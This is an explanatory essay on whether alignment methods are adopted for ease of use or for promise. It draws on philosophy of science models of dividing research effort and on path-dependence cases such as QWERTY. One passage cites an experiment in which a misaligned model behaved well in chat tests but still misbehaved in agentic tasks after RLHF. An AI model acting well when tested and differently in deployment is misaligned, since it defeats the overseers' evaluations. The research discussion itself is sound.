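# How ease of use shapes which AI alignment methods are adopted

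## What makes an alignment method easy, and what makes it promising

AI alignment researchers try to make artificial intelligence systems do what people intend. They have developed many competing methods, and researchers, companies and funders have to decide which get money, staff and computing time. A small team can try some of these methods this month with free software, while others require years of theoretical work or a new way of training AI from the ground up. One worry is that people in the field choose methods because they are easy to work on, when they should care most about whether the methods will still work on systems far more capable than today's.

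### Language models and how developers train them

Most current alignment work concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or piece of a word, from the text so far and adding it to the text. The model is a neural network, a web of simple computing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Training adjusts those strengths when the output is wrong, so nobody programs the predictions by hand.

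Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but has only learned to continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) compares the responses of two models to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base model Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and a note on the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the second stage, gives Bush's name and dates in office and stops.

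That second stage is post-training, which turns a text predictor into a usable assistant. Lambert divides it into three kinds of training. Instruction fine-tuning trains the model on example questions and answers. Preference fine-tuning, best known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), pushes the model towards answers that people like better. The newest kind rewards the model for correct answers on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

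Post-training can change a model considerably for comparatively little money. Lambert compares the base model to a Formula 1 car's chassis, which a team keeps for the season while it improves everything around it. When the Allen Institute for AI updated only the post-training of OLMoE Instruct, a small model, its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 hours of chip time on reinforcement learning for its R1 model, compared with 2.8 million on pretraining the base model. Post-training's share of computing is growing, but a research group that works on it can still start from somebody else's base model, and this strongly influences which alignment ideas people try.

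Trained models need aligning because training requires a target that a computer can score, and what people want seldom comes in that form. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define the alignment problem as the gap between the true objective and the proxy that developers train on. A cow detector trained only on cows in grassy fields may learn to look for grass, and then miss a cow standing on sand. In their driving example, engineers train a car to imitate human drivers. Model A predicts ordinary driving on wide roads slightly better than model B, but is much worse when a rare hazard appears. Rare hazards hardly affect the average score, so model A scores better even though it is more dangerous.

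An alignment method is any technique or line of research meant to make AI systems behave as intended, whether by training them, inspecting them or working out the theory. RLHF is a training method. In representation engineering, researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that are associated with a concept such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. Some researchers use mathematics to study what goals and agency are, without training any models.

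### Tractability

Tractability is how easily researchers can work on a method now. It depends on how simple the method is to implement, what software and infrastructure already exist for it, and how quickly they find out whether a change has helped.

A method is easier to implement when a team has less to build and get right. Classic RLHF trains a separate reward model on people's comparisons to score outputs in their place, then uses reinforcement learning to optimise the main model against those scores. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips both stages and trains the main model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Lambert describes it as solving the same optimisation problem "with fewer moving parts".

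A method is easier to adopt when it fits the infrastructure that other people have already built. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that RLHF, and a variant in which an AI supplies the feedback, combine readily with the sequence of pretraining and post-training that nearly every developer now uses. Iterated distillation and amplification does not combine readily with that sequence. In this method, a person splits a hard task into easier pieces for weaker AIs to solve, trains the AIs on the combined result, and repeats. The method assumes that a system acquires its skills and its good behaviour in the same process, so a laboratory cannot simply add it to a base model that already has the skills. Because fit also depends on the infrastructure, it can change even when the method does not. Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for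 cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Some alignment methods can be judged much faster than others. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast alignment with research on making models more capable, where a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, adjusts the training and repeats. Parts of alignment research work this way too. For example, researchers can automatically score sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. In the experiments behind *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents wrote up 1,601 methods against sycophancy and other failures of that kind, which would have been impractical if each method took a year to judge. A fast score can still measure the wrong thing,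 as with model A on its wide roads.

These components often go together, but not always. Mathematical work on agency needs little more infrastructure than a whiteboard, but researchers may wait years for any sign that they are on the right track.

"Tractable" also has another meaning, which can mislead. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked 53 specialists to rate areas of AI safety research from 1 to 5, and defined an area as tractable if a further $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback scored only 2.8, yet Dung and Mai count it among the methods that are easy to implement. Both can be true, because an extra $10 million may buy little progress on a method that any competent team can already run.

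### Promise, and why it is hard to measure

A method's promise is how likely it is, if developed, to keep working on systems far more capable than today's. A neglected method can therefore be promising even if no one has a working version of it.

O'Brien and colleagues use this word differently as well. Their promise score is importance multiplied by tractability, where importance means how far solving the area's core problems would reduce the risk of severe harm. That makes sense for a funder with $10 million to place. It is no help in asking whether ease crowds out promise, because ease is already inside the product. The separate ratings are more useful:

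| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (getting a model to report what it knows) | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 |
| Debate (two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge) | 4.1 | 3.5 | 10 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | 4.0 | 3.22 | 9 |

Each row had only eight to ten raters, so O'Brien and colleagues rightly ask readers to treat the figures as directional. Importance is also not quite the same as promise, because it assumes that somebody solves the problem. Still, the specialists evidently thought that an area could be very important but hard to make progress on.

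Promise is hard to measure mainly because the systems needed to test it do not exist. Even if they did, Bowkis and colleagues note, nobody could safely give one the chance to do serious harm to see what it did. Researchers therefore have to test methods on models weak enough for people to judge the results. Misalignment is also easier to detect in these models, because their intentions often appear in their written reasoning.

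A method that works on today's models may also fail on more capable ones, and sometimes it fails on the same model in a different setting. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers applied standard RLHF to a misaligned model. The model then behaved well in chat tests but still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model takes actions instead of only answering. If a method can fail when the setting changes, it might also fail when models become much more capable.

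Many methods depend on people recognising good work, which is a reason to expect trouble as models become more able. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) cites a study in which human evaluators with unlimited time missed over half of the critical errors in a model's summaries of short passages. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the example of a superhuman model that writes a billion lines of complicated code, which no human could supervise reliably. Casper and colleagues class this difficulty with evaluation as a fundamental limitation of RLHF, meaning that a full solution would have to be something other than RLHF. They distinguish it from defects that better practice could repair, such as careless or unrepresentative raters.

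Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a serious proposal for a better test. Developers would write down many separate requirements, each with its own test data and pass mark, train the model on some of them, and check the finished model on others drawn at random from the same pool. The test estimates the gap between how badly the model violates requirements in general and how badly it violates the ones it trained on. Their simplest estimator needs 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, where ε is the tolerated error and δ is the chance of exceeding it. Estimating the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, on a scale where violations run from 0 to 1, takes 3,506 fresh requirements and ten examples of each, plus an equal number of examples from the training requirements. That is a lot of work, but not an absurd amount. However, the guarantee covers only requirements that somebody can write down and score,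 and it applies only to the finished model that was tested. A method's promise depends on how the next, more capable model it produces behaves, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

That leaves argument and analogy. One approach is to ask whether a method relies on something that will stop being true. Dung and Mai, for example, conclude that RLHF will not scale to sufficiently superhuman systems, because human raters will no longer be able to tell whether a statement deserves approval. Another approach, which Bowkis and colleagues suggest, is to test a smaller version of the problem by having non-experts supervise work that an expert can check afterwards. Both provide evidence, but neither comes close to measuring how promising a method is, and informed people will continue to disagree about what the evidence shows. Any claim that the field passed over a more promising method is therefore uncertain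 too.

### Three claims about ease

Complaints about easy methods tend to run together three claims:

- Ease influences adoption.
- Ease wins at the expense of promise.
- The choice persists after better options appear.

Each needs its own evidence, and an invented example shows how far apart they can be.

Suppose twelve laboratories want their models to stop making up references. One method, Trim, removes bad examples from the training data, and a free software library does it in an afternoon. Another, Ledger, makes the model keep a record of its sources, and takes three months to build. Judging by the best arguments available, the two methods are equally likely to still work on much more capable systems. Ten of the laboratories choose Trim, but they would have chosen Ledger if the library had supported it instead of Trim.

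So ease heavily influenced adoption. The laboratories that chose the easier method didn't sacrifice any promise, because Ledger was no more promising. Two years later, somebody publishes a method that is clearly better than both, and all twelve laboratories switch to it within a few months, so the original choice didn't last either. If Ledger had been more promising from the start, ease would have led laboratories to adopt the less promising method, but the quick switch would have limited the damage to two years.

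A researcher's admission of having picked the convenient tool supports the claim that ease influences adoption, but it doesn't show that a more promising method was passed over or that the convenient one persists. To show that a more promising method was passed over, one has to identify an alternative that people at the time had good reason to think more promising. Even then, the choice may have been sensible, since an idea can deserve research effort without being the one most likely to turn out best. To show persistence, one has to show that a better option is available and that the field still doesn't switch, perhaps because of lock-in, where switching has become hard even when the alternative is better. Persistence is also a matter of degree. In Hooker's best-known case, neural networks went decades without suitable hardware, then became the field's dominant approach once it was available.

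There is no general reason to distrust an alignment method because it is easy to use. A method that many people can run gets more testing and more repairs, while a safer method that is too expensive or reduces performance too much may never be used. For example, Dung and Mai judge representation engineering easy to apply, yet find it open to only two of the seven general failure modes they consider, compared with five for RLHF. Their analysis is exploratory, as they say, but it is enough to show that a method can be both easy to use and promising.

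Popularity alone therefore doesn't show that a method is promising. O'Brien and colleagues warn that newcomers and funders may drift towards the most visible laboratories and the prevailing paradigms, in which case a method would gain some of its following simply because it was already popular. If nearly every laboratory uses RLHF or DPO, the reason could be that the method is merely convenient or that it is the best idea anyone has had.

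## When it is reasonable to pursue the easier method

A researcher can have good reason to work on an idea without having good reason to believe it. In 1980 nearly all medical researchers thought that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. The acid theory had produced reasonably successful treatments, and a landmark study suggested that bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren still pursued the theory that bacteria caused many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for their work. *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons* (Fleisher, 2022) argues that they acted rationally by the standards of science, even though the evidence at the time favoured the acid theory.

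### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

This argument rests on a distinction the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1977 between accepting a theory and pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it, for example by refining it, applying it to new cases or testing it. An idea that deserves this effort is called pursuit-worthy. If scientists worked only on theories they already accepted, no new theory could collect the evidence it needed to be accepted.

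The same distinction applies to alignment methods. A laboratory can work on RLHF without believing that RLHF will control superhuman systems. Proving that it won't would not be enough to show that the laboratory should stop.

Laudan also proposed that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most significant problems in total, but that it is always rational to pursue the one solving new problems fastest. His example is John Dalton's atomic theory. The rival theory, on which each chemical element bonds more readily with certain others, had a century of support. Dalton's had serious difficulties, but it predicted that substances combine in fixed ratios, which gave chemists many new measurements to make.

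Laudan's rule makes some sense, because a fast-moving field tends to have easy problems left for newcomers. But *Scientific Promise* (Fischer, 2026) raises several objections to it. A new theory has no track record, so the rule gives the first people no reason to work on it. The past may also be a poor guide to the future. Particle physicists have found no new fundamental particles since the Higgs boson in 2012, but a more powerful collider might still find some. Laudan also doesn't specify which period to count, and particle physics looks very successful over the whole twentieth century.

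The most important objection here is that a theory's rate of progress depends on how many people are working on it. *Rationally warranted promise* (Duerr and Fischer, 2025) gives the example of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which stagnated between about 1925 and 1955 before a very successful revival. By Laudan's rule it wasn't worth pursuing in those decades, but a theory can also stagnate because most physicists are working on something more fashionable.

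Suppose 200 researchers work on one alignment method and solve 20 problems a year, while five work on another and solve one. Under Laudan's rule, a newcomer should choose the first method, although researchers on the second solve twice as many problems each, on average. The newcomer's work then raises the first method's rate further. So if a method became popular because it was easy, its popularity will make it look more promising under the rule. Comparing problems solved per researcher would help, but not for a method that nobody has tried.

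In 1992 the philosopher Laurie Anne Whitt offered a broader list of signs of promise. Some concern past performance, such as whether a theory has become more accurate or has spread to new problems. Others are available before much work has been done. One is a good analogy, like Ernest Rutherford's comparison of the atom to the Solar System, which showed physicists what to look for next. Another is a workable experimental strategy, perhaps with a powerful new instrument. On Whitt's account, good tools therefore help make a theory promising. But Fischer notes that signs like these are too abstract to decide between two particular projects.

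### Weighing gain against cost

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce thought about research as an economist might. There are far more hypotheses than anyone can test, and testing each one costs time, energy and money, so researchers should look for the best return. Fischer writes this idea as a formula:

PW(R) = EEG(R) − C(R)

PW is the pursuit-worthiness of a research project R, EEG is its expected epistemic gain (the expected gain in knowledge), and C is its cost. The expected gain is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

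Ease rightly counts for a lot in this formula. Duerr and Fischer point out that existing infrastructure and expertise lower the cost of a project. Quick tests can also raise the gain because, as Fleisher argues, a test advances inquiry even when the theory fails it. If two methods offer the same expected gain, the cheaper one is the better choice. The laboratories that chose Trim over Ledger in the earlier example were right, since the two methods were equally promising.

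The choice is harder when the project that takes more work might achieve more. Suppose a laboratory can fund one of two projects. The first, Patch, would train today's language models to express uncertainty. The second, Groundwork, would look for a way to find out what a model knows without relying on its answers. The laboratory measures everything in researcher-years, and values an improvement to today's models at 10 and a method that still works on far more capable systems at 100.

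| | Patch | Groundwork |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 2 | 10 |
| Chance of improving today's models | 80% | 20% |
| Pursuit-worthiness, if that is the gain | 8 − 2 = 6 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| Chance of a method that works on far more capable systems | 1% | 15% |
| Pursuit-worthiness, if that is the gain | 1 − 2 = −1 | 15 − 10 = 5 |

Patch is clearly the better choice if the laboratory wants to improve today's models, and Groundwork is better if it wants to solve the final problem. The laboratory could run five projects like Patch for the price of Groundwork, but Groundwork would still be better for the final problem, because five scores of −1 are worse than one score of 5.

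So it makes little sense to call Patch pursuit-worthy without saying for what goal. *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, by Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer, defines pursuing something as rational for someone if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals. A company that wants a better chatbot by spring can reasonably choose Patch. It would be wrong to choose Patch on the first measure and then defend the choice as progress on the second, which is roughly the "streetlight" criticism that some people make of alignment research.

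The result also depends heavily on the 15% estimate for Groundwork. If the true figure is 8%, Groundwork scores −2 and Patch is ahead again, although neither project is then worth its cost. The laboratory can check its 80% estimate for Patch within months, but it has no comparable way to tell whether Groundwork's figure is 8% or 15%. Fischer acknowledges such limits. An exact calculation needs gains and costs in the same unit, a complete list of outcomes and a probability for each, and these may all be unavailable in foundational research.

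### How far ahead research success is predictable

The philosopher Jamie Shaw takes this doubt further. According to Fischer, Shaw's evidence comes from studies that compare reviewers' scores for papers and proposals with the work's later results, such as citations or influence on policy. Shaw concludes that success is somewhat predictable over less than five years, but not over longer periods. Shaw argues that for long-range research, we may as well treat all proposals as equally likely to succeed, and that choosing between them is a matter of taste.

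Shaw limits this conclusion to what he calls luxury science, which has no deadline set by practical or moral needs. An example is an experimental test of Hawking radiation, the faint glow that black holes should give off. Urgent science, such as developing a vaccine against a fast-spreading virus, does have such a deadline, and Shaw thinks reasoned choices are possible there.

If Shaw is right about long-range research, that is quite a good argument for easy methods. When nobody can tell which of several projects is most likely to reach a distant goal, the main thing left to compare is the effort each one takes. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because citations partly reflect how many people work on a topic and so have some of the same bias as Laudan's rate of progress.

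Fischer objects that foundational research has deadlines too. If a project takes so long that nobody can build a career on it, researchers leave, and the result may be lost for good. Particle physicists already worry that without a successor to the Large Hadron Collider, young physicists may have no experiment to train on. Fischer agrees that foundational research is harder to predict, but thinks this is because it seldom answers a well-defined need. Researchers can't plan it step by step, and they often have to change course when interim results surprise them.

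Alignment research fits partly into each of Shaw's categories. It is urgent if far more capable systems are coming soon, but parts of it are as foundational as basic research in physics, and a deadline doesn't make their results easier to predict.

### Whether a software library is the right kind of reason

Some reasons for choosing a project seem unrelated to science, even when they help the research. Fleisher imagines a scientist, Sammy, who is slightly more productive on afternoons when she has had a good sandwich. She must choose between theories A and B, which are studied in different laboratories, and only the laboratory for theory A is near her favourite sandwich shop. Being near the shop would help her make discoveries, but it seems absurd to call that a scientific reason to pursue theory A.

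Fleisher argues that people are bad at weighing very small considerations. If Sammy counts all of them, including the weather and the noise from the neighbours, she will never reach a decision. If she counts only a few, she will probably give them too much weight. The practice of inquiry therefore does better with a rule that excludes such considerations altogether.

Fischer's reply to Fleisher suggests that a ready-made software library differs from the sandwich shop. If Fleisher excludes sandwiches because they matter so little, then a practical factor that matters a lot should count, such as a library that cuts three months of work to an afternoon.

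However, Fischer distinguishes the worth of a theory from the worth of its research setting, which includes the facilities and other practical conditions around it. If every food shop near laboratory A closed, theory A would be just as interesting as before. Similarly, a library is a good reason to work on Trim now, but it isn't evidence that Trim will keep working on more capable systems.

The distinction is useful in practice because people can change a research setting. If nine laboratories would each spend three months building Ledger, a free library could save them up to 27 months in total. But a laboratory that considers only its own time has no reason to write the library and will keep choosing Trim.

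### What is best for a researcher and what is best for a field

In another of Fleisher's invented cases, an archaeologist named Archer must choose between two theories of where a style of pottery came from. He could pursue the first in pleasant weather, but the topic is so crowded that little important work remains. The second would mean miserable weather, but almost nobody is working on it, so Archer could contribute a great deal. Fleisher argues that Archer has a scientific reason to choose the neglected theory, whether or not he cares about the truth, because doing so would do more for the field.

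Philosophers therefore distinguish between individual and communal pursuit-worthiness. A project may be a poor choice for a researcher who lacks the training or equipment, but the field may still need someone to do it. The ulcer case shows how badly a field can divide its effort. Close to 0% of researchers were working on the bacterial theory in 1980, though Fleisher supposes, for illustration, that a reasonable person at the time would have given it a 15% chance of being true.

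Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, turns this into a mathematical model. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-rays, or guess and build models out of toy parts. Everyone agrees that X-rays are more likely to work, so everyone uses them, and they are still working on the problem.

In the model, a method with n people working on it succeeds with probability p(1 − e^(−kn)). Here p is the chance of success with unlimited workers, and k is how quickly extra workers bring the method close to that limit. To keep the algebra simple, Kitcher assumes that the two methods never both succeed. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the first method is

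n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

With 100 chemists, p₁ = 0.6 for X-rays, p₂ = 0.3 for toy models and k = 0.1, the community has a 60% chance of success if everyone uses X-rays. The formula gives a best split of about 53 on X-rays and 47 on toy models, which raises the chance to 89%. The last 47 chemists would add almost nothing to the X-ray work, so they contribute much more by working on toy models.

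Selfish chemists would come close to this without anyone directing them. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. Chemists will then leave a crowded method when they have a better chance of winning with another. With these numbers, they settle into a split of 68 and 32, which leaves the community's chance of success less than one percentage point below the best possible.

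Kitcher gives both methods the same k in this calculation, but notes that one method may respond faster to effort than another, which is a reasonable way to represent ease. Suppose two methods each have p = 0.45, but k is 0.2 for the easy one and 0.05 for the hard one. The best split of 100 people is then 26 on the easy method and 74 on the hard one, which gives an 89% chance of success. If the 100 were prize-seekers, 52 would choose the easy method, and if everybody chose it, the chance of success would be 45%. The easy method needs fewer people because a few are enough to bring it close to its maximum chance of success. A field of seven people or fewer is too small for this, so all of them should work on the easy method.

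The result is worse for methods that achieve almost nothing until enough people are working on them, perhaps because somebody has to build the tools first. Kitcher models this with a chance of success that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off as more people join. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential, with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3 again, and all 100 chemists start on the first method. A chemist who switches alone cuts their chance of winning the prize from 0.6% to 0.1%, so nobody switches. The community's chance of success stays at 60%, though dividing the chemists between the methods could raise it to 90%. If eight chemists switched together, each would have a slightly better chance of winning than before, and Kitcher suggests that the head of a large laboratory could arrange this.

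These results depend on strong assumptions. Kitcher admits that real scientists have only a rough sense of the probabilities, and he treats the exact figures as an idealisation. The philosopher Michael Weisberg's project page, *Division of Cognitive Labor*, reports that he and Ryan Muldoon found such models behave quite differently when two key assumptions are slightly weakened. Kitcher's general case for dividing effort is therefore safer to rely on than any particular split.

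Kitcher's chemists know the odds from the start, but the scientists in Zollman's (2007) *The communication structure of epistemic communities* have to learn them. In this computer model, scientists repeatedly choose whichever option looks better and share their results with the colleagues they are connected to. Early bad luck can make the better option look worse. If everyone hears about it, everyone may drop that option, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities whose members knew less about each other's results were sometimes more reliable, though also slower.

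There isn't enough evidence to conclude that researchers should talk to each other less. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, found that the benefit of less communication depends on the model's settings, and they call cutting communication a robustly poor recommendation. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that whatever keeps scientists working on different theories can also delay agreement on a successful one. In a 2010 paper quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, Zollman similarly argued that limited information and stubborn scientists can each preserve useful variety, but together they preserve it for too long.

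The ulcer case shows that the danger Zollman describes is still real. Marshall and Warren had trouble getting a hearing even after they had results, because their colleagues had already decided that the bacterial theory was false. Fleisher points out that such consensus reinforces itself, since a field discourages work on ideas it has rejected. A field can also get stuck without rejecting anything. In Kitcher's gloomier case, the chemists stay on the first method only because the second needs many workers before it produces results. A method that improves as more people use it can keep its lead in a similar way.

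## How an early lead can become hard to reverse

In Kitcher's basic model, each extra chemist on a method adds less than the one before, so the group does best by spreading out. Many technologies instead become more useful as more people use them, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how this can leave everyone with the worse of two technologies, even though each person made a sensible choice.

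### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur's simplest example is a small table from a 1989 paper, which Liebowitz and Margolis (1998) reprint in *Path Dependence*. Newcomers choose between technologies A and B, and the payoff from each depends on how many people have already adopted it. These are some of the columns:

| Previous adoptions | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
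| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 34 |

The first adopter would get a benefit of 10 from A or 4 from B, and chooses A. That makes A slightly more attractive to the next person, who also chooses it. After 50 people have chosen A, a newcomer would get 15 from A but still only 4 from B, because nobody has used B and so it hasn't improved. If both had been used equally, B would have matched A after 30 adoptions of each and then surpassed it. Zollman's scientists drop the better option because early results mislead them, whereas Arthur's adopters correctly judge each technology's current benefit.

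The size of the loss depends on whether the payoffs in the table keep rising for people who have already adopted. If they do, as with a telephone network, 100 adopters of B would end up with 34 each, compared with 20 each for A. Arthur meant that adopters keep the payoff available when they chose. In that case, if payoffs rise once every ten adopters, the first 100 people get 1,450 in total from A and would have got 1,750 from B. The totals are equal at 70 adopters. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, by Liebowitz and Margolis, gives a total of 2,090 for B and puts the crossover at 50, but neither figure follows from the table.

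Paying people to adopt B could rescue it, but the subsidy needed grows with delay. At the start, it would take about 90 in total, with 6 for each of the first ten adopters and 3 for each of the next ten, after which B's payoff matches A's. The total rises to about 260 once 50 people have adopted A, and to about 510 after 100. Rescuing B may also stop being worthwhile. If 50 people have adopted A and only 50 more are coming, the newcomers would get 850 in total from A but only 500 from B, so it is better to stay with A even if starting with it was a mistake.

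In this example, A wins whatever order people arrive in, but luck matters when people have different preferences. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the argument, Arthur (1983) imagined two types of adopter, one that naturally prefers A and one that prefers B, arriving in random order and in equal numbers.

Suppose the first type gets 10 from A and 8 from B, the second type gets the reverse, and each previous adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its payoff. While the numbers are close, everyone follows their own preference. But when A is 21 adopters ahead, its lead is worth 2.1, which outweighs the other type's preference for B. Both types now choose A, so its lead can only grow. In general, someone who would get b from B and a from A without any other users switches to A when

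n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

where n_A and n_B are the numbers who have adopted each technology, and s is how much each adopter adds to the payoff. A matching limit applies on B's side.

Until one side reaches its limit, each arrival is equally likely to raise or lower the lead by one. With these numbers, reaching a limit takes 441 arrivals on average. An observer who knew everyone's preferences could predict that one technology would take over, but not which one. Early accidents matter because a technology that happens to be seven adopters ahead has a two-in-three chance of winning, even though it is no better than its rival.

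An early lead does not become hard to reverse in this way if extra users make a technology less attractive. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as builders run out of good dam sites. In Arthur's model, two technologies like that share the market. Two technologies that improve with experience may also share it if the improvements run out before either has a large enough lead.

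### Where increasing returns come from

Some increasing returns come from improvements in the technology itself, such as the experience that engineers gain by using it. Others come from having more users to connect with. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.Net, gives the example of a railway, which gains more from a track gauge when more of the railways it connects to use the same one. Research methods have counterparts to both:

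| Source | In industry | In a research field |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Supersonic aircraft improved quickly once designs had flown | Papers record what went wrong with a method and how to fix it |
| Shared tools | Factories install machinery that fits the existing technology | Researchers build software, datasets and benchmarks for the method |
| Trained people | Typists learn the keyboard that most offices have | Supervisors teach students the methods they know |
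| Compatibility | Trains can run onto connecting lines | Teams can compare results and build on each other's models |

Expectations can strengthen all of these effects. A student may learn a method because laboratories seem likely to hire people who know it, and laboratories then have a reason to use it because they can hire trained students.

But a popular method's advantages can also help its rivals. Preference data that a company collects for RLHF can also train a model with DPO, so collecting it helps both methods. Lock-in requires benefits that rivals cannot easily share, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that technologies often differ in this way. The early choice in Arthur's table is a bad one only if the technology that starts behind gains more from each extra user. They see no general reason to expect this when both technologies benefit from networks of users.

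### The QWERTY keyboard

The best-known story of lock-in is about the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. His machine's typebars, the arms that carry the letters, tended to jam when a typist struck keys in quick succession. The typebars hit the paper from underneath, so the typist noticed a jam only on lifting the carriage. Sholes spent six years rearranging the letters to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over manufacture and made the last changes to the layout, putting all the letters of TYPE WRITER in one row so that salesmen could type the name quickly.

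QWERTY's early lead was small. The United States probably had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rival designs soon did away with typebars. Some of these rivals used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row held the letters DHIATENSOR, which can spell over 70% of English words.

David attributes QWERTY's success to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the beginning. Typists wanted to learn the layout that most offices had, and offices wanted machines that most typists could use. Retraining a typist was expensive, and employers had little reason to pay for it because the typist could take the new skill to another firm. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of machines without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

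David argued that this process had made the wrong keyboard standard. August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey had patented another layout in 1932, and David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

This last claim has not held up well. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. In their 1998 survey, they trace most of the claims for Dvorak's layout to his own writings. Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak also supervised the Navy study, which Liebowitz and Margolis call transparently rigged in his layout's favour. Several other studies found that the layout had little or no advantage.

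The Navy figure is also hard to reconcile with David's own explanation. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, an employer would have profited even if the typist left after a month. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that large firms with many typists could have switched without waiting for anyone else.

David's account is still a plausible explanation of why one layout became standard, but it doesn't show that a better one lost. The Ideal keyboard can't replace Dvorak's as the example of a better layout, because David's case for it rests on how often its letters occur, not on tests of typing speed.

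People kept repeating the story anyway. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) quotes Steve Wozniak, one of Apple's founders, comparing the company's loss of market share to the fate of the Dvorak keyboard. Economists have made similar claims about other technologies, including nuclear reactors. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a 2009 laboratory experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. This suggests that lock-in is not easy to produce, although people in a laboratory market have not spent years learning a skill they would have to give up.

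Video recorders are a clearer case of an early lead that did not last. Sony began selling its Betamax recorder in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and buyers wanted to record whole films and football games. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, VHS was outselling Beta within months of its American launch in 1977, and by 1984 every manufacturer except Sony had adopted it. Buyers could see the benefit of longer recording for themselves, but people choosing between two alignment methods can't easily see how the methods would differ on systems that nobody has built.

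### When lock-in is an error

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which differ in whether anyone lost by the early choice and whether the loss was avoidable. The invented methods Trim and Ledger can illustrate them:

- **First degree:** The early choice persists but does no harm. Trim and Ledger are equally promising, and laboratories keep using Trim because they already have it.
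- **Second degree:** The choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known. Five years later, a new kind of model exposes a flaw in Trim that no earlier test could have found.
- **Third degree:** The loss was avoidable. People had enough information to see that Ledger was better, and there was a practical way to switch that would have cost less than it gained, but the laboratories stayed with Trim.

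They count only the third degree as an error. Blaming people for not using information that didn't exist yet makes little sense, since even a reasonable choice can turn out badly. And an alternative isn't really better if the effort of switching outweighs the benefit. Suppose Ledger would save the laboratories 20 researcher-years, but rewriting their software and retraining their staff would take 25. The laboratories are then right to keep Trim, even if they all wish they had started with Ledger.

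Ignorance does not always excuse a poor choice, however, because people can sometimes find out which option is better. Liebowitz and Margolis discuss a 1991 model by the economist Robin Cowan in which trying a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is. Individual adopters have too little reason to experiment, because much of the benefit goes to those who come later. A central planner would count that benefit and might avoid lock-in, so Liebowitz and Margolis class this as a third-degree case. By the same reasoning, if a three-month trial could have shown that Ledger was better, the field may have erred by not running it.

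They are much less sympathetic to the claim that a technology would have been better if people had invested in it. Their example is that electric cars might have beaten petrol ones after decades of work on batteries. They point out that nobody can refute this, because nobody knows what that work would have discovered. Supporters of a neglected alignment method are often in the same position. They may be right, but to show that the field made an error, they need evidence from the time, such as an encouraging small trial that nobody followed up.

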